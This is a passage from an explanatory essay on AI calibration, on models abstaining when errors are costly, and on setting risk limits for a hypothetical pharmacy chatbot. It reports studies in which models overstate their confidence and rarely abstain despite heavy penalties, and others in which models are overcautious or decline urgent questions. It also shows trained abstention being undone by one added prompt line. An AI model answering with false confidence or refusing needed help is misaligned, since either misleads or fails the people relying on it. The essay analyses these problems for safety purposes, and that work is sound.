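Calibration also varies with the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a quiz on reading charts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got 97% right, and their stated confidence averaged 89% and 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98% confidence but got only 84% right. In a harder test, six models had to find facts in a folder of financial documents that included irrelevant material, and got 68% to 81% right. Sánchez writes that a model doing this kind of work states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. If so, no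 confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But the test had only 41 questions, and the grading affected some of its conclusions.

### Why calibration can fail on unfamiliar questions

Calibration is an average over a particular set of questions, so it may not hold for a different set. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its answers about medicines and gets 90% right on a test that mostly covers common ones. It might still be right only half the time about rare medicines, at the same stated confidence. These errors would barely affect the test result if the test included few rare medicines, but a parent whose child takes one would be at much greater risk of getting a wrong answer.

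Moon found such a failure by adjusting models' confidence to match their accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then applying a threshold of 0.75 to another set whose subjects ranged from popular to obscure. The models answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. When Moon swapped the two sets, the adjusted confidence made the models too cautious instead.

Open problems in mathematics are an extreme case because they have no known answers to calibrate against. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then gave a probability of success for each and tried to settle them. It was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities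 to the conjectures it did settle. Choosing the conjectures this way probably exaggerated the overconfidence, since those on which the model overrated its chances were more likely to make the list.

Models can be underconfident too. On questions that *ConfidenceBench* classes as unknowable, strong models defaulted to 25% confidence, although they guessed right far more often than that. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence, but it matters when failing to answer would do harm.

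Ganesh and colleagues found that methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, so they would probably miss an error that a model repeats every time, such as the tetracycline answer.

### Whether models abstain more when errors cost more

Even a well-calibrated model can fail to account for the stakes when deciding whether to answer. To test this, researchers tell models how many points they will lose for a wrong answer and check whether the models abstain more often as the penalty rises.

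In 2025, Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in maths, medicine and science, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right scores far lower than one that abstains every time.

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1

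*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The researchers then applied the threshold formula to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers adjusted the scores for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score zero.

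| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decided | Score when the formula decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

The formula improved the scores of all ten models in the comparison, so their stated confidence contained information they had not used. But none scored above zero, because they were so overconfident that the formula didn't make them abstain often enough. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because its stated confidence was the lowest.

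The models that Kalai and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper responded better. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by abstaining every time. The models may have responded better partly because the prompt stated the threshold, so they did not have to work it out from a penalty. The questions were also about obscure facts, which may have made the models less sure of their answers. Scores improved when the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

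Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how often a model answers more than the stakes do. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models at a threshold of 0.75. They abstained on 20% of questions, but on 91% after Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were also far too cautious at the 0.5 threshold, where they answered only 7% of the questions. Applying the same threshold to their recalibrated confidence raised that to 46%, and 71% of those answers were right.

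*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in Gemma 3 27B. With one prompt, the model abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. Of 20 other prompts the researchers then tried, 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model has weighed the stakes. To test for that, a tester has to change only the stakes and see whether the abstention rate changes.

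Training works better than instructions, but it has limits. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models on maths problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but raised abstention to 34%. When they trained a single model to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 across the separate models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer method that trains one model to follow different confidence targets without outside software to decide whether to answer.

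Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained a version of the open model OLMo 3 to abstain according to a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% after Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". Many users ask for short answers. Moon used only one training recipe, though, and other methods may be more robust.

Ordinary users also don't state a penalty. A parent who asks about a dose will not mention that L is 99, so the model has to infer the penalty or the company has to set it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests what products do without such instructions. It scores document-search assistants with a penalty of 4, which implies a threshold of 0.8, but does not tell them the rule.

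Until models reliably adjust to the stakes themselves, a company can use separate software to apply a confidence threshold for each type of question. The threshold should allow for error in the model's confidence, just as Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety when setting limits for whole models. If tests show that a model is right about doses only 97% of the time when it states 99% confidence, the software should not release those answers unchecked. The company does not know how large the margin should be for types of question it has not tested, so a dangerous answer to one of those questions needs a check from outside the model, however confident the model is.

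## Setting limits for a whole product

A confidence threshold controls which questions a medicine chatbot answers, but it doesn't limit how many people the chatbot injures. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time gives 10 wrong answers in 1,000, and 10,000 in a million. Somebody also has to decide how much harm the whole product may do, and what happens if it exceeds that limit.

### The Berkeley recommendations

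Raman and colleagues recommend considering three things together: how competent the model is and how uncertain its answers are, how much harm its errors could do in a particular use, and how far false information could spread. They want the strictest limits for uses such as medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing, where they also want a person involved no matter how certain the model's answers are.

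They don't explain how to combine the three, and their sample threshold for the spread of misinformation uses "x%" and "y%" instead of numbers. This is partly deliberate, because they think each sector should choose its own figures.

Where uncertainty and risk are both high, Raman and colleagues would forbid sensitive uses whose benefits don't justify the risk. Uncertainty here can mean the model's low confidence in its answers or the assessor's doubt about the risk, and the assessor's doubt is easy to overlook. Suppose testers estimate that each of two chatbots would injure two people per million answers, and the limit is five. The plausible range is one to three for the first chatbot and zero to 40 for the second. Both meet the limit on the central estimate, but only the first meets it at the top of the range, which is one of the tests they suggest. The second needs more testing before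 anyone relies on it.

They treat a risk as intolerable, whatever the benefits, if misinformation causes immediate severe harm that rapid spread could make worse. Their example is false claims about vaccines in a pandemic. People who refuse a vaccine may fall ill and infect others, and a longer pandemic also damages the economy. The example fits the "severe" and "spread" parts of the definition better than the "immediate" part, since those who refuse may not catch the disease for months. Like FABLE, the definition does not fit a fatal dose recommended in private well, so the stricter limits for sensitive uses have to cover that case.

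A company can turn these recommendations into seven steps:

1. Name the use.
2. List the credible consequences of a wrong answer.
3. Grade each consequence by its size, the number of people affected and its reversibility.
4. Set a tolerable rate.
5. Test the product against that rate.
6. Monitor the product after release.
7. Fix in advance what happens on a breach.

The rest of this section applies them to a hypothetical pharmacy chain that wants to launch a chatbot for questions about medicines. The chain's figures are invented.

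### Naming the use and its consequences

The chain at first says only that the chatbot will answer about a million questions a year from adults who have bought or collected medicines, that it will not diagnose or prescribe, and that no pharmacist will read the answers before customers do.

This covers only the uses the chain intends. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that assessors also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Parents will ask about their children's doses even if the terms of service restrict the chatbot to adults. The chain has to either include those questions in its assessment or have the chatbot pass them to a pharmacist.

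Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and Raman and colleagues suggest starting with a limited number of scenarios. The chain picks four:

- The chatbot recommends too much of an antihistamine, and the customer is drowsy for a day.
- It fails to mention that ibuprofen can be dangerous with certain blood pressure tablets, and the customer's kidneys suffer.
- It approves taking a cold remedy with paracetamol tablets, although both contain paracetamol, and the customer's liver fails.
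- It declines an urgent question, and the customer waits too long to get help.

The last scenario is included because refusals can also do harm. The chain therefore decides to send urgent questions straight to an emergency line and to count any failure to do so as an error.

### How reach turns errors into injuries

In an early trial, 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. The chain estimates that customers act on 5% of the wrong answers, and that 10% of those who do are injured.

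1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50 injuries

With 1,000 answers a year, the same chatbot would probably injure nobody, since the expected number of injuries is 0.05. A small trial with no injuries is therefore weak evidence that a large launch would be safe.

This calculation counts only people who ask the chatbot themselves. Customers may also post its answers online, where others copy the advice. The best-known measure of that kind of spread comes from research on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public debate. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts these operations into six categories.

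| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media have repeated it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people have repeated it |
| 6 | It has led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

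Raman and colleagues suggest using the Breakout Scale to assess the spread of misinformation, and note that OpenAI uses it to rate covert influence operations. The scale is quick to apply because an analyst doesn't have to measure whether anyone's behaviour changed, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains.

That convenience also makes it a poor measure of harm. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess influence is to compare what people did with what they would probably have done otherwise. A false claim could reach Category 4 because newspapers were mocking it.

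The scale can also make a dangerous error look minor. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds it suitable for operations that try to go viral but less suitable for others. The pharmacy chatbot could privately give 10,000 customers the same wrong dose without reaching even Category 1, because no community would be discussing it. The pharmacy chain should count answers first and use the scale only to decide how urgently to respond if customers start sharing one.

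### Grading harms without misranking them

The chain now divides the 50 expected injuries among the consequences it listed.

| Injury | Size while it lasts | People per million answers | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness or stomach pain | Mild | 40 | Full recovery within days |
| Kidney injury | Serious | 9 | Recovery within weeks, with hospital treatment |
| Liver failure | Grave | 1 | Permanent damage or death |

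Many organisations would next place each injury on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". Raman and colleagues favour adapting a risk-matrix method from other industries, but not using it alone.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found mathematically that these grids can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. Each of the first machine's leaks is negligible, so its overall rating is medium, while the second machine's is high, even though the first loses far more fuel in total.

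5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week

Risk grids give the worst results when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, as is usually the case with medicines. A grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. It would rate a harm with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 as medium because one score is high, and a harm with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 as low because neither is. Multiplying the scores reverses that order, giving 0.035 for the first harm and 0.14 for the second.

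0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035

0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

The "low" risk is four times as large. Cox calls grids "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would do better. He also found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

Better grid design helps a little. People who used a grid whose cells grow with the risk answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly, according to *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to communicate risk. It is safer to multiply likelihood by severity whenever there are usable numbers, and to keep grids for sorting harms that are obviously far apart.

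Averaging can also hide a serious harm. If an assessor grades a product from 1 to 3 on twelve aspects and gives one a 3 and the rest a 1, the average is only 1.17, even if the 3 is for the risk of killing someone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that organisations build for their own use, avoids this by letting a single high grade raise the whole product's tier. For the pharmacy chain, the one case of liver failure should determine how strict the limit is, even though the other 49 injuries are less serious.

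The grades depend on who gives them. Cox points out that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because the categories need interpretation. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same verdict. Evaluators can agree more easily on "more than three nights in hospital" than on "serious", so defining the chain's grades in such terms can remove some of the disagreement.

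For the rest, it needs a rule about whose rating counts. Suppose three pharmacists review each answer, and each independently spots 80% of the dangerous ones. If all three must agree that an answer is dangerous, the chain will catch about half of the dangerous answers, but if one pharmacist's rating is enough, it will catch nearly all of them.

All three: 0.8³ = 0.512

At least one: 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

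Wu and colleagues counted a medical error as severe only if all three doctors agreed, which makes sense for a study meant to have few disputed cases. A company screening for danger should usually require less agreement and accept more false alarms.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

Older industries set limits on how often a disaster may happen. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator calls a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Other safety rules require companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a company that meets a limit may still have to reduce the risk further.

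AI developers mostly set limits on a model's abilities, which they use as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that this leaves out much of the context that determines whether harm follows.

The pharmacy chain sets its limit in terms of harm. It estimates that its pharmacists' advice over the telephone leads to one case of liver failure per ten million answers, and decides that the chatbot may do no worse. From the earlier figures, it can work out how often the chatbot may be wrong. Since one injury in 50 is a liver failure, the chance that a wrong answer leads to one is:

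0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The tolerable error rate is the tolerable rate of liver failure divided by that chance.

0.0000001 / 0.0001 = 0.001

The chatbot can therefore be wrong at most once in 1,000 answers, compared with once in 100 during the trial. But the 5% of customers who act on wrong answers is only an estimate. If the real figure were 10%, the limit would have to be one wrong answer in 2,000, so the chain sets it there to be safe. Raman and colleagues would leave a similar margin by setting the limit where the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe".

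One reason to make the limit stricter as more people use the chatbot is that total harm grows with use. At 100 million answers a year, the tolerable rate would permit ten liver failures a year instead of one every ten years. But each customer would face the same risk as before, and the number of people who got useful advice would have grown in proportion. A looser limit for small products would also be unfair, because the customers of a small pharmacy deserve as much protection as those of a large one.

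The better reason for extra caution with a large product is that one error can reach many customers at once. If an update introduces a wrong dose for a medicine, every customer who asks about it that day may be told the wrong dose before anyone notices. The chain can keep one error-rate limit for products of all sizes and cap how many customers receive a new version in its first week.

### What a test can show

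To test whether the chatbot meets the limit, the chain asks it questions and has pharmacists check the answers. The simplest test allows no failures. A product with reliability R has a probability of Rⁿ of getting through n independent trials without a failure. The tester chooses n so that a product just below the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

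n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Reliability | Failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Raman and colleagues cite 95% reliability with 95% confidence as a common standard for validating healthcare products. That standard would be far too weak for the pharmacy chatbot. A chatbot that just met it could give 50,000 wrong answers in a million, which would injure 250 people based on the chain's other estimates.

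As an example of a stricter standard, they cite the one for emergency injectors, which treat severe allergic reactions and opioid overdoses. They say the US requires 99.99% reliability and equate this with one failure in 100,000, but 99.99% allows one failure in 10,000.

The source settles which is right. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) recommends 99.999% with 95% confidence, so the Berkeley paper has dropped a nine. The slip matters because the FDA considered a failure rate of about one in 10,000 and judged that it would probably lead to unacceptable numbers of injuries, and perhaps recalls. It also considered one in a million, but thought that such a strict target could cause shortages. (The guidance isn't binding, and FDA lists it as a draft.)

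The FDA chose such a high standard because a person in an emergency may have only one chance to inject the drug, and nobody can test a single-use injector beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot when the user has to act at once and can't undo the result.

The pharmacy chain needs 5,990 correct answers in a row. At two minutes each, a pharmacist would need about 200 hours to check them. Checking enough answers to meet the injector standard would take almost 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one person. An AI grader would be quicker, but one like Moon's would make mistakes about 60 times as often as the chatbot is allowed to.

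A test that allows no failures also often rejects good products. A chatbot that is wrong once in 4,000 answers has half the error rate the limit allows, but only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing one failure in about 9,500 trials would give the chain equally strong evidence and raise the same chatbot's chance of passing to about 31%. Developers who complain that such tests reject safe products have a point, but the remedy is to run a larger test rather than weaken the standard.

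All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the chain took 60 questions and reworded each one 100 times, it would have 6,000 trials but might learn about only 60 topics. It should draw the questions at random from those that customers ask, and add a test on dangerous medicines that few people take. It also has to repeat the test with new questions whenever it changes the model.

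### Harms too rare to test directly

Engineers can use a fault tree to study a failure that is too rare to appear in a test of affordable size. They break the failure down into the smaller events that have to happen first and measure each one separately. The FDA suggests this for injectors, where the failure might start with a blocked needle or a safety cap that won't come off.

The pharmacy chain can do the same for its most dangerous questions and add checks to make a failure less likely. Suppose the model gets 1% of these questions wrong, software that compares each answer with a drug reference misses 1% of the errors, and a pharmacist misses 10% of the errors that remain.

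0.01 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00001

Only one answer in 100,000 would be wrong when it reached a customer, which matches the injector standard. The chain could check each part with hundreds of trials rather than 300,000.

The multiplication works only if the parts fail independently. The FDA tells manufacturers to look for common causes of failure, and an AI product can easily have one. If the model and the checking software rely on the same drug reference and it contains a misprint, the software will approve the model's mistake. If this happens with one in ten of the model's errors, the software's miss rate rises from 1% to about 11%. The chain should therefore use a different reference for the check and test the software with errors the model has made.

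A fault tree also can't include a failure nobody has thought of. That is a reason to release the chatbot in stages, as Gans's model of learning through use would favour, and to keep looking for errors after launch.

### Monitoring, and what happens on a breach

If the chatbot stays within its limit, the chain can expect a liver failure less than once every ten years. Waiting for one would be a serious mistake, because the chain can detect a problem much earlier by tracking wrong answers, which are far more common than injuries.

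Each week, pharmacists check a random sample of 500 answers. At the limit of one error in 2,000, they should find about one error every four weeks. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 1%, they could expect five in a week. The chain sets its alarm to go off at three errors in a week. With the error rate at the limit, that would happen by chance about once in nine years, while the faulty update would have an 88% chance of setting off the alarm in the first week.

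A random sample might still miss an error about one rarely used medicine, so the chain also collects complaints, asks hospitals to report suspected cases, and watches for posts that share the chatbot's advice. People won't report every injury, so these reports can show that a problem exists but not that the product is safe.

The chain then writes down what it will do in each case:

- **One answer that could have caused permanent injury:** the chatbot stops answering questions about that medicine within an hour, and gives instructions that a pharmacist has approved.
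- **Three errors in a weekly sample:** the chain goes back to the previous version while it investigates.
- **An error rate above the limit in two successive months:** it withdraws the chatbot, and brings it back only after a full test with new questions.

In all three cases, the chain first contacts the customers it can still protect from harm. It also assigns these decisions to the head pharmacist, whose pay doesn't depend on how many people use the chatbot.

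AI companies tend to leave these details vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety documents of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken largely from established risk management. Most of the documents use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Vague wording leaves room to respond sensibly to something unexpected, but it also lets a company do nothing after a breach without breaking its promise.

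Not every breach should lead to withdrawal. Raman and colleagues accept that crossing some thresholds should lead to more safeguards instead of a halt. A company that expects to have to withdraw its product whenever it detects an error has a reason to stop looking for errors, so the chain's first two responses are cheap and easy to undo.

### Who should set the limit

The pharmacy chain profits from the chatbot, and it chose its own tolerable rate. It could just as easily have chosen one liver failure per million answers. The trial version would then have passed, and no one could have found a problem by checking the arithmetic.

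AI developers are in the same position. The median score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No company explained how it had decided what level of risk to accept, and almost none had asked outsiders or the public. None stated its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. The assessment covered what companies had written, not what they did, and some have revised their documents since. But a limit that outsiders cannot examine gives the public little protection, even if the company observes it.

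Some developers also measure their risk against their competitors'. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but less so if every developer does the same. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double in ten releases.

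1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water, and Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope. A fixed standard avoids the problem. The pharmacy chain measured its chatbot against its own pharmacists, and that standard doesn't change if other chatbots get worse.

Raman and colleagues propose that regulators decide how much harm is acceptable and that developers prove their products stay below that level. They cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risks. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the most advanced models still have no authoritative, universally accepted thresholds, although governments called for them at the Seoul summit in 2024.

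The best argument for leaving limits to developers is that they know the most about their models, and a regulator might demand something impossible. The injector guidance suggests that a regulator can draw on the industry's knowledge and still set the limit itself. The FDA looked at manufacturers' recent applications, saw that 99.999% was achievable, and then set the target.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may describe their products favourably to get a lower risk category, which the IMDRF grid allows. A regulator can counter this by judging the product on the questions customers ask, which the pharmacy chain has on record.

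Deciding how much risk to accept also involves value judgments. Domino and Weedon argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that supposedly objective risks reflect human choices about what to name, measure and address. The chain chose to count liver failures, but a different assessor might have counted the customers who stopped seeing a doctor. People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Somebody who lives three hours from a clinic might want the chatbot even with an error rate of one in 500, while somebody who lives above a pharmacy has little to gain from it.

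Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that most people would not accept the trade. The evidence for the second claim is a poll: 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Neither figure shows what error rate people would tolerate in a medicine chatbot.

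Altman is right that some harm is unavoidable, since every limit above zero accepts some, including the FDA's one failed injection in 100,000. Austin's stronger point is about who sets the limit. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input and for panels representing different interests. For the pharmacy chatbot, such a panel might include patients, pharmacists and people who have no doctor nearby. It could choose the tolerable rate of liver failure and leave the pharmacy chain to calculate the error rate this allows, run the tests and publish the results.
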